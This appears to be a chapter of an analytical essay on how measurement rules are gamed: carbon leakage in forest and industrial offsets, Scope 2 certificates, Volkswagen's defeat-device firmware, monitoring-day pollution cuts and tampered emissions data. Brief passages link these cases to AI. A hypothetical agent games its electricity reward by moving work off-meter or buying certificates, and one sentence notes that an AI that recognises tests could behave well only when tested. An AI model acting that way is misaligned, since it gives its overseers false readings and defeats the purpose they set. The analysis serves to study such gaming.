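The 80 percent rate comes from a study of logging restrictions that began in the late 1980s in the federal forests of the Pacific Northwest. David Wear and Brian Murray found that more than 80 percent of the lost harvest moved to other forests in North America. When Haya used the figure in a brief, Murray (2019) wrote to California legislators that the brief had misinterpreted the research.

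Murray's main objection was that the study had tracked timber, not carbon. Much of the logging moved to the American South, where forests hold less carbon than those in the Northwest. Higher timber prices can also lead landowners to plant trees on farmland, which offsets some of the loss. A second study that Murray co-wrote estimated carbon leakage from protecting forests at less than 10 percent in the Pacific Northwest and 20 to 30 percent in the South, and suggested it could be high in the Northeast and the Lake States.

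These lower estimates may also be too low because the second study left out leakage to other countries, whereas the first had traced about 26 percentage points of its leakage to Canada. Murray also cautioned that the estimates were more than ten years old and described hypothetical programmes.

Newer modelling supports the distinction between harvest leakage and carbon leakage. Daigneault, Sohngen and colleagues (2025), in *A globally relevant data-driven assessment of carbon leakage from forestry*, simulated projects around the world and found that harvest leakage is nearly always positive but is a poor guide to carbon leakage, which can be negative. Carbon leakage is negative when owners elsewhere respond to higher timber prices by conserving or improving their forests, which then store more carbon. In slides on an earlier version of the work, Daigneault (2024) put carbon leakage at 15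 to 35 percent for projects that delay harvests and −15 to −10 percent for projects that permanently protect forest.

Both the funders and the users of this research have an interest in its findings. According to The Nature Conservancy's *Forest Carbon Projects May Help More Than We Thought*, the Conservancy led the study with two universities, Meta was among the funders, and the researchers have already used the results in a leakage tool for Verra. Kurt Krapfl, director of forestry at the carbon registry ACR, writes in *Carbon Markets 101* that the findings confirm that ACR's deductions are conservative.

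A more basic limitation is that the study simulated leakage rather than observing it. Economic models of this kind usually assume that forest owners have perfect information, but real owners may not plant trees in response to a price change they barely notice.

Filewod and McCarney give another reason to doubt any low estimate of leakage. A project that really takes timber off the market should lead other loggers to cut more. If they don't, the owner may never have intended to log, in which case the project fails the additionality test instead.

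### What a higher flat rate changes

Washington State raised its leakage rate for forest management projects from 20 to 40 percent in June 2026. The Department of Ecology also requires owners to enrol all the forest they own in the same local watershed so that they can't shift logging to a neighbouring tract, though they could still shift it to a more distant one. The department decided that research was not yet good enough to set a separate rate for each project. California's rules have gone a decade without a scientific update, according to Mason (2026), and its regulator must give the legislature a study of offsets by 31 December 2026.

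A higher flat deduction for leakage reduces the total number of credits but gives developers no reason to prefer projects that leak less. Suppose one project saves 100 tonnes of emissions on its own land and causes 80 tonnes elsewhere, while another saves 50 tonnes and causes none. The second project cuts net emissions by 50 tonnes and the first by only 20, but with a flat deduction of 40 percent, the first earns 60 credits and the second earns 30.

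Filewod and McCarney prefer to avoid leakage by choosing projects that don't reduce the supply of anything, such as restoring abandoned land or producing the same output with lower emissions. Where a project does reduce supply, they recommend deducting leakage at the highest plausible rate unless the developer can show that it is low.

### Factories that took work from cleaner rivals

Leakage can also undermine a project that meters its main quantity. Adipic acid is an ingredient of nylon, and making it releases nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas. In the 1990s, some manufacturers installed equipment to destroy the gas, although they earned no credits for doing so. Others installed it later under the CDM and earned credits for each tonne they destroyed.

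Schneider, Lazarus and Kollmuss (2010), in *Industrial N2O Projects Under the CDM*, found signs that adipic acid production moved from plants outside the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) to plants earning credits under it during the economic downturn of 2008 and 2009. They estimate that about 20 percent of the credits issued to adipic acid plants for those two years, or 13.5 million, did not represent real reductions.

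In a hypothetical example, two plants each generate nitrous oxide equivalent to 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of acid and destroy 90 percent of it, but only the second earns credits for doing so. If an order for 1,000 tonnes of acid moves from the first plant to the second, the emissions from making it stay at 10,000 tonnes. But the second plant earns 90,000 credits, which let buyers emit 90,000 tonnes that they would otherwise have had to cut.

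The credits gave these plants a large advantage over their competitors. Carbon Market Watch's *Industrial Gas Projects Caused Millions of Phantom Emission Reductions, New Study Shows* (2010) reports that in some cases the credit revenue exceeded the cost of making the acid.

The evidence in *Industrial N2O projects under the CDM* consists of figures on production, plant utilization, and international trade, which cannot prove why a particular customer changed supplier. Philippe Chauveau, of the chemical company Solvay, pointed out that new producers added considerable output between 2011 and 2014 although they could not earn credits. Some of the earlier growth at credited plants might therefore have happened without credits. That possibility is a weaker explanation for a shift in production during a recession, when the older plants had spare capacity. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge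 that carbon markets led plants to destroy more nitrous oxide than ever before.

To prevent leakage, the CDM limited credits to a plant's existing production capacity. Carbon Market Watch complains in *Board fails to address carbon leakage from adipic acid projects* that the Executive Board then overruled its own experts on how to interpret that limit. Even a strict capacity limit allows leakage in a downturn, because a plant running at half capacity can double its output without exceeding the limit.

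### Scopes 1, 2 and 3

Electricity buyers can lower their reported emissions without moving any production, through what is called resource shuffling. Suppose California counts the emissions from the power it imports. A utility there could switch from a coal plant in another state to an old hydroelectric dam, while the dam's former customers switch to the coal plant. California's total would fall although both plants ran as before. According to Murray's letter, California has rules against resource shuffling, which have probably reduced the problem without eliminating it.

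Most companies divide their emissions into three scopes, following voluntary rules called the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Scope 1 covers direct emissions, such as those from a company's own boilers and trucks. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity and other energy the company buys. Scope 3 covers everything else in its value chain, from producing its raw materials to customers' use of its products. Scope 3 can make up as much as 90 percent of a company's reported footprint, according to Green Building Law Update, an environmental lawyer's blog.

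The scopes overlap on purpose. A tonne emitted by a coal plant counts in the power company's Scope 1 and the data centre's Scope 2, and it may also count in the Scope 3 of every business that rents the data centre's computers. This does no harm if each company uses its total to look for emissions to cut, but it becomes a problem when somebody adds the totals together or uses them to decide who should pay.

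California will soon require large companies to publish these numbers. In June 2026 the state's regulator, CARB, moved to defer the first deadline for Scopes 1 and 2 to 10 November, according to its *California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2026). Scope 3 reporting is due to begin in 2027.

### One data centre with two totals

Consider a data centre that uses 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year on a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol recognises two ways to calculate its Scope 2 emissions. The location-based method multiplies the electricity by the grid's average:

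100,000,000 kWh × 0.4 kg = 40,000 tonnes

The market-based method calculates emissions from what the company has bought. Each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity creates one certificate, which its producer can sell with the power (bundled) or separately (unbundled). If the data centre buys 100,000 unbundled certificates from wind farms elsewhere on the continent, its market-based emissions are zero, even though its metered electricity use, its power supply and the local coal plant are unchanged.

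David Patterson, a computer scientist at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, compared the two methods in a post for SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects. The table shows 2023 emissions in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

| Company | Location-based emissions | Market-based emissions | Unbundled certificates as a share of energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
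| Google | 9.3 | 3.4 | 0% |
| Apple | 1.2 | 0.003 | 9% |
| Microsoft | 8.1 | 0.4 | 53% |
| Amazon | 15.7 | 2.8 | 58% |

Google's emissions are 15 percent higher than Microsoft's by the location-based method and more than eight times as high by the market-based method. Apple's total falls almost to zero by the market-based method even though it uses few unbundled certificates, so a company can report low emissions without relying heavily on them. Microsoft has since said it will stop buying unbundled certificates.

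Patterson argues that unbundled certificates barely reduce emissions. They are cheap, and a company can use one from any hour of the year and almost anywhere on the continent. They give the owner of an existing wind farm extra income but don't lead anyone to build another. *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (Bjørn and colleagues, 2022) makes a related criticism. Long-term contracts to buy power from a new wind farm have a better claim to cut emissions, because they can help the developer finance it.

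### Matching electricity hour by hour

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is revising its Scope 2 guidance. One option would require companies to match their electricity consumption with clean electricity from the same local grid in the same hour. Patterson reports that this option did best of the five in a working-group poll.

Suppose the data centre uses half of its electricity by day and half by night, and buys 100 gigawatt-hours of solar power from its own grid. Its reported emissions are zero under annual matching. Under hourly matching, the solar power covers only the daytime half, so the other 50 gigawatt-hours count as 20,000 tonnes. To lower that figure, the company would have to buy wind or geothermal power, pay for batteries, or run fewer computers at night.

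Patterson puts the emissions from Google's electricity in 2023 at 135 kilograms per megawatt-hour by the market-based method, 212 with hourly matching and 366 by the location-based method. Patterson also says that several academic studies found that hourly matching speeds up the decarbonisation of the whole grid, partly by creating demand for newer technologies. Google adopted hourly matching as a goal before the revision and buys no unbundled certificates, so the revision would improve how it compares with its competitors.

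The strongest argument against the proposal is that saving a tonne of carbon has the same effect on the atmosphere wherever it happens. Electricity in Seattle, which comes largely from dams, emits about 80 kilograms per megawatt-hour, compared with about 840 in coal-powered West Virginia. A new solar farm funded by a Seattle company would probably save far more carbon in West Virginia, but under local matching the company would get no credit for building it there. Hourly records also cost money, and a small firm might respond by buying no clean power at all.

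The two sides are partly answering different questions. Hourly matching describes how a company's own electricity was supplied. The argument for West Virginia is about how much the company's spending changed emissions, which depends on what would have happened without that spending. A Scope 2 total that included this effect would need a baseline, which would bring the same difficulties that baselines cause for carbon credits.

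### Wood and wildfires

A boundary rule can also exclude emissions that a meter could measure accurately. A power station that burns wood pellets emits carbon dioxide that an instrument in its chimney could measure, but energy accounts usually record it as zero. This rule is meant to avoid counting the same carbon twice, since national inventories record the loss in a separate land-use account when the tree is felled.

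Counting the carbon from burned wood in the country where the trees were cut works if both countries' accounts are complete and both affect somebody's decisions. Suppose a power station burns imported wood and emits 1,000 tonnes. Its own country records zero, and the exporting country records a loss of 1,000 tonnes from its forests. If the exporter has no limit on forest emissions, nobody pays for the 1,000 tonnes. The station's operator can then save money by replacing coal with wood, even if the forest takes many decades to grow back.

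Some emissions are missing from the main account. *Emissions Omissions*, an article by Leehi Yona in the Harvard Environmental Law Review, describes how California left wildfires out of the inventory it uses to judge progress towards its climate targets. Over two decades, the fires' average annual emissions roughly equalled those of all the state's diesel vehicles. California's regulator did publish a separate estimate of the fires' emissions. A state could reasonably argue that some of the forest will grow back and that it can't control every fire. But Yona points out that people and their infrastructure start most fires, and that the state can reduce the risk.

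What an inventory leaves out can affect what a government does. An official in British Columbia told Yona that if the province had to correct its accounting methods, "we wouldn't be clear-cutting old growth rainforest."

### Passing emissions along with the goods

Robert Kaplan of Harvard Business School and Karthik Ramanna of Oxford have proposed a system in which each tonne of emissions has one owner at a time. A company records its direct emissions as a liability in a ledger and adds the emissions embedded in the goods it buys. When it sells a product, it transfers that product's share of the total to the customer.

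In a hypothetical supply chain, a mine emits 10 tonnes to produce iron ore and passes them on to a steel mill. The mill emits another 80 and passes 90 to a carmaker, which emits 10 and passes 100 to car buyers. If all three companies instead reported the emissions of the whole chain, their totals would add up to 300 tonnes. Under the ledger, a mill also benefits from measuring its emissions and cutting them. Ramanna complains that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol lets a company report an industry average as its own performance.

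In UNSW Business School's *Carbon accounting is broken. Here's how to fix it*, Ramanna says that the system is grounded in the conservation of mass and energy. Conservation constrains total emissions but does not determine how to divide them among products. Suppose a furnace emits 100 tonnes while making 90 tonnes of metal and 10 tonnes of a by-product that sells for as much in total as the metal. Dividing the emissions by weight assigns 10 tonnes to the by-product, while dividing them by revenue assigns it 50. A company free to choose would assign more emissions to whichever product had customers who cared less about them, so the system needs fixed allocation rules and auditors to enforce them.

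Ramanna acknowledges that the ledgers depend on auditors, inspectors and courts, and that companies might transfer emissions to firms outside the system. One remedy, which the European Union has considered, is to charge imports without verified accounts as if they came from some of the dirtiest producers. Exporters with lower emissions would then have a reason to prove that their emissions are lower.

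The ledger also changes who is responsible for emissions from fossil fuels. An oil company would pass on the emissions from drilling and refining, but those from burning the fuel would belong to the customer. Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, supports ledger accounting and compares Scope 3 to holding McDonald's responsible for its customers' weight. His position suits Exxon, since burning a fuel causes most of its emissions, but it deserves to be taken seriously because drivers decide how far they drive. Critics can reply that oil companies' investments and lobbying influence how much oil the world burns.

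### When a boundary choice is gaming

A boundary choice counts as specification gaming only if it defeats a purpose that people agree on. Exxon and its critics disagree about the purpose itself. Both can accept the same exhaust measurements and still disagree about whether a seller should be held responsible for its customers' emissions, so a more accurate instrument would not settle the dispute.

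If the agreed purpose is to reduce emissions, however, the data centre's use of certificates is specification gaming, because its reported total falls from 40,000 tonnes to zero while the amount entering the atmosphere probably barely changes. This is true even though the rules permit it and the managers may sincerely believe that they bought clean power. A company can similarly lower its Scope 1 emissions by selling a coal plant to a competitor that keeps running it.

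Intent is harder to judge, but a company's behaviour can provide evidence of it. A company that argues for a rule on principle should accept it even when it raises the company's own total. One that switches between reporting location-based and market-based emissions from year to year, depending on which look better, is choosing the rule by its result. The forest developer who left exports out of its leakage calculation followed a common convention in climate policy, under which each country is responsible only for emissions within its own territory. Following this convention may be honest, but a developer who uses it to claim a saving for the whole atmosphere has ignored most of the places where higher emissions could cancel that saving.

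### Side effects outside an AI objective

AI researchers use the term "side effects" for harm that an agent causes to things its objective does not cover. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a task in which a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can never get it out. The reward depends only on the number of steps and whether the agent reaches the goal, so the agent has no reason to take the slightly longer route that leaves the box movable.

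Suppose an agent manages computing for a company with two data centres and is rewarded for reducing the electricity metered at the first. It could move work to the second centre, an example of activity leakage. Its designers can prevent this by metering both sites, much as Washington requires owners to enrol neighbouring forest. The agent might then move the work to a rented cloud service, whose electricity neither meter records. If the designers instead rewarded a low market-based total, the agent would earn more by buying 100,000 certificates than from any improvement in efficiency.

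A flat deduction for unmeasured harm would not help, because it would reduce the reward for a harmful plan and a harmless one by the same proportion. The penalty has to rise with the harm, so someone has to measure or estimate the harm from each plan. Designers can do this for the rented servers by asking for the provider's electricity records. It would be much harder to tell whether the agent's purchases of clean power had caused another customer to use coal power.

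## Defeat devices and other ways of behaving well only when measured

Leakage moves emissions to places that a meter doesn't cover. A measured party can also move emissions to times when nobody is measuring, by changing its behaviour while it is being measured. The instrument is accurate and nobody has tampered with it, so a second instrument beside it would give the same readings.

The best-known example is Volkswagen's diesel scandal. It mainly concerned nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog, rather than carbon dioxide. It is still relevant to grounded rewards because regulators relied on a physical reading from a reliable instrument, and Volkswagen gamed it for at least six years.

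### A test that a car can recognise

A car has to pass an emissions test before its manufacturer can sell it. The test usually takes place on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. A driver follows a drive cycle, which sets the car's speed for every second, while instruments analyse the exhaust.

The main American cycle, FTP-75, imitates a trip through a city with frequent stops. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that it lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 11.04 miles and averages 21.2 miles per hour. Regulators publish the cycle and fix conditions such as the laboratory's temperature, so that every manufacturer faces the same test and an outside laboratory can repeat it. Manufacturers therefore know in advance how far a car will have travelled at each moment of the test, and few real journeys follow the same pattern.

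Manufacturers also have a reason to switch emission controls off, because the controls can clog filters or use extra fuel. A diesel engine makes less NOx if it feeds some of its exhaust back into the cylinders, but it then makes more soot, which clogs the particle filter. New York State alleged in a lawsuit that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000. Another type of control traps NOx in a catalyst, which fills up within five minutes, and the engine has to burn extra fuel to clear it.

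General Motors exploited a simpler difference between the test and the road in the early 1990s. Testers left the air conditioning off, and the company's Cadillacs used a richer fuel mixture whenever it was on. This fixed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide above the limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

### Three cars on California's roads

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, hired West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in ordinary driving. The university received about $69,000 for the work, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

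For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three cars with a portable exhaust analyser and drove them on five routes in California, including highways, city streets and a mountain road. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. California's air regulator tested two of the cars in its own laboratory.

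| Car | NOx on the road, compared with the US limit | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | Less than 40% of the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. The laboratory cycle included a cold start, which normally increases NOx emissions, and the road trips did not, so the laboratory figure should, if anything, have been higher.

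Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they cautioned that their results applied only to these three cars. Car B stayed under the limit on flat highway with cruise control on, so hills and traffic might have explained some of its emissions elsewhere.

Cars A and B were Volkswagens. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits the study with prompting the official investigation. On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of breaking the Clean Air Act. The agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* says that the cars' software turned the emission controls fully on only during a test, and that the cars emitted up to 40 times the NOx limit in normal driving.

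Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million American cars, according to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015). The worldwide total was 11 million. The company has so far paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad.

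### What the software sensed and changed

Contag and colleagues worked out how the device operated by studying firmware, the software built into a car's engine computer. They got some of it from a Volkswagen website for repair shops and some from hobbyists who modify their engines. The test detector appears in the technical documents as an "acoustic condition".

When the engine started, the software checked whether the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil were within wide ranges. They nearly always were, so the software treated nearly every start as the beginning of a test. It then kept comparing the distance the car had covered with upper and lower limits for the time elapsed. Each pair of limits enclosed one or more official drive cycles, and a typical version from 2009 had seven pairs. Once the car had gone outside all seven, the software switched to its road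 settings.

Suppose one pair of limits allows a car to have travelled between 4.5 and 5.5 kilometres after ten minutes (invented figures). A commuter who has driven 12 kilometres on a motorway by then can't be following that cycle.

The detector did not have to be very accurate. If it mistook a commute for a test, the car ran cleanly for a while. The opposite mistake could have exposed the company, so the software treated every trip as a test until it had evidence otherwise. An AI model that can recognise tests could do the same.

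Some firmware from December 2014, when California was already investigating Volkswagen, had a looser pair of limits that matched ten different test cycles but would also have matched many ordinary trips. The software therefore ruled out those cycles if the driver turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second, because a car being tested on rollers doesn't turn corners.

The result of these checks could change how much fuel the engine injected and how much exhaust it recirculated, among other settings. Contag and colleagues wrote a program to search for the device and ran it on 963 firmware images, of which it could analyse 924. It found the detector in 406 of them, and in 333 at least one pair of limits was active. In at least 247 images, the detector changed the settings for exhaust recirculation. The researchers used whatever firmware they could get, so these figures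 don't measure the share of Volkswagen's cars that had the device.

The program took less than two minutes per image on average, far less than a laboratory test. But it could find only detectors that worked by comparing time and distance, so the researchers had to examine the Fiat 500X by hand. They found a timer that made the car clear its NOx catalyst less often after the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as an official test. Fiat Chrysler had said that its diesel cars had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test. A timer can have much the same effect as such a mechanism, although it doesn't literally detect a test.

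Both carmakers bought their engine computers from Bosch. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch had written the code for both devices, which the carmakers then enabled through their choice of settings.

### Official carbon dioxide figures

A car's official carbon dioxide figure can also be too low even without hidden software. The European Union sets each manufacturer a target for the average emissions of its new cars and judges compliance by laboratory results. A manufacturer can lower those results by preparing the test car carefully, for example by fitting tyres that roll easily.

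Researchers found that the gap in Europe between official figures and drivers' fuel records grew from less than 10 percent in 2001 to about 40 percent in the mid-2010s. This growth suggests that manufacturers were getting better at the test, since hills, luggage and air conditioning would explain a steady gap but are a poor explanation for a widening one.

The EU introduced a more demanding drive cycle in 2017, and new cars now carry a meter that records the fuel they use. The European Commission published the first results from these meters in 2024. Petrol cars registered in 2021 emitted about 24 percent more carbon dioxide than their official figures, and diesel cars about 18 percent more. Plug-in hybrids emitted 3.5 times their official figures.

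The hybrids did so badly because their official figure includes an assumption about their owners. In simplified form,

official emissions = (1 − *u*) × emissions with the engine running

where *u* is the share of driving that the rules assume people do on battery power. Take a hybrid that emits 150 grams per kilometre with its engine running. If *u* is 80 percent, its official figure is 30 grams. If the owner seldom charges it and drives only 30 percent of the distance on the battery, it really emits 105 grams, or 3.5 times as much. (This car is invented to match the Commission's average.)

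Even if the laboratory measures the 150 grams perfectly, the official figure will still be wrong, because it relies on an assumption about how often owners charge the car. The manufacturer doesn't control that, and it uses no defeat device. But it benefits from the assumption, because selling plug-in hybrids helps it meet its target even if nobody charges them.

### Clean air every sixth day

Regulators can also leave gaps in time by measuring only on certain days. Many American monitors for particulate matter, the fine particles in polluted air, run one day in six. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site costs about $21,000 a year on that schedule and $41,000 if it runs daily. The agency publishes the calendar of monitoring days before the year begins.

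*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare monitored days with the other five. The satellite estimates particulate matter from how it scatters and absorbs sunlight, whether or not the monitor below is running. Between 2001 and 2013, the air around 1,193 monitoring sites contained 1.6 percent less particulate matter on monitored days than on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7 percent when a county's pollution had been above the annual standard in the previous month, and it disappeared when the air had recently been clean.

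A small gap can matter to a county close to the limit. Suppose the limit is 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and a county averages 15.2 on unmonitored days and 14.9 on monitored ones. Its official average is 14.9, so it passes, but the true average is 15.15. (The county is invented, but 15 was the annual limit for the finest particles during the study.)

Hardly anything else in a city follows a six-day cycle, so an innocent explanation is unlikely. Zou also found no gap where nobody had a reason to create one, either around monitors that ran every day or around monitors that followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When the EPA's network lost a six-day monitor, the gap there closed. Pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and changed little on the others, so people had apparently been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than postponing it.

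It is less clear who was responsible. The standard applies to a whole county, so a single factory would gain little by cutting back alone. Local governments have more at stake, and they can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were 10 percent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. That increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so warnings can't explain much of the gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which often have spare capacity and may find it easier to slow down for a day.

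This is a milder case than Volkswagen's. The air was cleaner on monitored days, and warning people about pollution is part of a government's job. But the record was misleading because the monitored days were unlike the rest.

Where monitors ran every third day, the gap was less than 0.3 percent and not statistically significant, though Zou found signs that some of those sites were open to gaming too. Monitoring more often doesn't help if the operator can choose when to stop. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors for suspicious shutdowns when forecasters expected bad air, and identified 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that showed this pattern.

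### Where lawful tuning becomes cheating

American law defines a defeat device mainly by its effect. It is a control that makes the emission system less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet, unless an exception applies, such as protecting the engine from damage. European law has a similar definition, but the two systems differ in how a manufacturer obtains an exemption (ICCT, 2016). In the United States, a manufacturer applying for approval must list every control that reduces the emission system's effectiveness, state what it senses and justify it.

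After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90 percent exceeded the NOx limit that they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit, according to an article from the University of Michigan. The manufacturers generally did not hide the controls responsible, but argued that the exceptions covered them.

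Courts have since disagreed about what counts as a defeat device. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software can be one without recognising a test. The software in that case kept the emission controls fully on only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius and below 1,000 metres, and the court ruled it a defeat device because Europeans often drive in colder weather.

The English High Court took a narrower view in July 2026, in a case brought by about 1.6 million claimants against diesel manufacturers. Its summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), states that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and must have the purpose of making the emission controls work better during it. Evidence that the controls work less well on the road is not enough. Both sides had agreed that the cars did not have to meet the laboratory limits outside the laboratory. The judge,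 Sara Cockerill, declined to follow the EU ruling and found that it rested on a factual error, according to the law firm Clifford Chance in *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026).

The court examined 20 sample vehicles from five manufacturers. It found prohibited devices in one Mercedes and two Peugeot or Citroën models, according to Leigh Day (2026), a firm representing the claimants. Mercedes had already removed its device, which controlled coolant temperature, in a 2015 update. Cockerill also found that this device had not made the emission controls less effective (Claims Journal, *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions*, 2026). Under a broader definition, she would have found devices in cars from all five manufacturers, but most of the allegations would still have failed.

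On 8 October, the High Court refused the claimants permission to appeal (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026), but their lawyers plan to ask the Court of Appeal for permission directly (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). The manufacturers are seeking more than £120 million towards their legal costs (Law360, *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*). Mercedes has argued that it owes its customers nothing because they lost nothing (Law360, *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*).

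A definition based on purpose protects a manufacturer whose engine needs the exemption, but the evidence of purpose is probably in software and internal documents, which outsiders rarely see. A definition based on effect seems easier to apply, since anyone with a portable analyser can measure a car's emissions on the road. However, Cockerill found no entirely satisfactory way to isolate a single setting's contribution to NOx.

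A car that emits six times the limit in ordinary driving defeats the limit's purpose of keeping the air clean. Like the data centre's certificates, this is specification gaming even if the courts find it lawful.

### Testing on the road

European officials were already working on road tests before the scandal broke. An ICCT report (2014) combined measurements from 15 diesel cars on 97 trips, and most of its European data came from members of the European Commission group that was drafting the road-test rules. Since September 2017, new models in the EU have had to pass a road test for NOx as well as the laboratory test. The car carries a portable analyser during city, country and motorway driving.

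The rules at first let a car emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later 1.43 times. They allowed this excess partly because portable instruments are less precise. For a diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, the road limit was 168 milligrams and then 114. A car that emitted six times the laboratory limit, or 480 milligrams, would have failed both road tests.

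Emissions in ordinary traffic have fallen too. Roadside surveys, which analyse the exhaust of passing cars with a beam of light, have found much less NOx from diesel models approved under the new rules than from earlier ones. Because these surveys measure cars on everyday trips, they would not have shown such an improvement if manufacturers had merely programmed cars to detect the new test.

Software can recognise a drive cycle more easily than a road trip because traffic makes every trip different. If it can't distinguish the test from a commute, it has to keep the emission controls on for both. However, the rules limit the temperature, altitude and style of driving in a valid test, and a manufacturer could relax the controls outside those limits. The result can also depend heavily on the route. Car C in the West Virginia study met the American limit on every type of route except the mountain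 road, where it emitted about ten times the limit, so a tester who stayed on flat ground would have passed it.

A short trip can also miss occasional events. Car B burned the soot out of its particle filter about every 756 kilometres, and the number of particles in its exhaust rose at least a hundredfold while it did so. A 100-kilometre test drive started at a random point would have only about a 13 percent chance of including the start of a cleaning.

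Road testing has done less to improve official carbon dioxide figures. The EU's road test sets no carbon dioxide limit, so a plug-in hybrid can pass and still have an official figure that assumes its owner charges it regularly.

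## Tampering with instruments, samples and records

Volkswagen changed how its cars behaved without touching the exhaust analysers. A polluter can instead commit measurement tampering, which means changing the reading while behaving as before. People have done this at several points between the gas in a chimney and the figure that reaches a regulator.

### From the smokestack to the regulator

In continuous emissions monitoring, instruments in a smokestack record pollutant concentration and gas flow. A probe draws gas from the stack, and a heated line carries it to an analyser. Technicians calibrate the analyser by feeding it gas of a known concentration, and sometimes take their own measurements alongside it. A data logger converts the signal into hourly figures, corrects them for extra air that dilutes the gas, and sends them to the regulator. The plant later summarises the figures in a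 report.

Tampering can begin before any gas reaches the analyser. InforMEA, a database of environmental law, summarises a criminal case in which local environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an interfered with the sampler at an air-quality station. The station measured city air rather than emissions from a chimney. It was automatic and sent readings to a national centre every hour, but this did not protect the data because the officials had changed the air going into the instrument.

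Neglect can spoil a reading at the same steps as tampering. Inspectors in the city of Datong found a bent sampling line at one factory, according to 大同市生态环境局's *行政处罚决定书* (2025), a penalty decision. The factory had also never checked some of its monitors against a reference method, so their data had long been invalid. The decision does not show that anyone meant to hide pollution.

Intent is just as hard to establish when the fault is in the data logger. At a chemical company in Zibo, a wrong correction setting made NOx look 90 percent lower than it was, according to a 2026 decision reprinted in 半岛网's *在线监测数据失真 淄博临淄聚发化工有限公司被淄博市生态环境局罚款 2 万元* (2026). The error was almost exactly a factor of ten, so it could have come from a misplaced decimal point. The city treated it as a breach of monitoring rules and fined the company 20,000 yuan (about $3,000), the legal minimum. But Guangzhou's environment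 bureau classed a wrong value for the same kind of setting as tampering by the contractor that ran the monitor (广州市生态环境局, 2021). Inspectors found the Zibo error partly by luck, because they had come in response to an alert about a different group of pollutants.

Many tests still need a person to take a sample and a laboratory to analyse it, and investigators have found results that were made up. In Anhui province, one laboratory's records showed two workers collecting gas at four places within one minute, using three containers, and repeating this three times the same morning. According to 凤凰网's *安徽省生态环境厅发布2026年第二批生态环境执法典型案例* (2026), another laboratory issued 154 false reports over a period that continued after it had closed.

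Workers at a Chongqing laboratory did visit the sites, but they swapped or diluted samples, or took new ones when the originals failed. Investigators compared the sampling records with motorway checkpoints, factory gate logs and data from the workers' phones. They identified 167 false reports, and courts sentenced three people, according to 凤凰网's *重庆一公司伪造167份监测报告，三人获刑！* (2026).

The many Chinese examples partly reflect how often Chinese authorities publish their cases, and they do not show that tampering is more common there. *Texas lab CEO sentenced for falsifying dozens of wastewater test results* (Kite, 2026) reports that an American laboratory's chief executive was sentenced to a year in prison and fined $250,000 for falsifying results over three years.

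None of these cases involved altering data on its way from the logger to the regulator, which is unnecessary for someone who controls the sample or the settings.

### Checking stack monitors against a satellite

Individual cases cannot show how common tampering is. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) looked for signs of it in a larger group of plants by comparing their monitor readings with satellite data that the plants could not influence.

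In July 2014, China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide (SO2), a harmful gas that coal plants emit. The limit for existing plants fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most places, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous regions. The researchers collected hourly stack readings from 256 plants in four provinces, from November 2013 to July 2016. They averaged satellite readings of SO2 over a circle of 35 kilometres around each plant.

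The satellite detects gas from every source in the circle, so the main comparison used 35 plants that each had at least half of the local generating capacity. The researchers estimated how much each measure changed at the deadline, adjusting for season and differences between plants. They also adjusted the satellite data for weather. The table converts their estimates to percentages.

| Regions | New limit (mg per cubic metre) | Change in stack readings | Change in satellite readings |
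|---|---|---|---|
| Less polluted | 200 | −28% | −19% |
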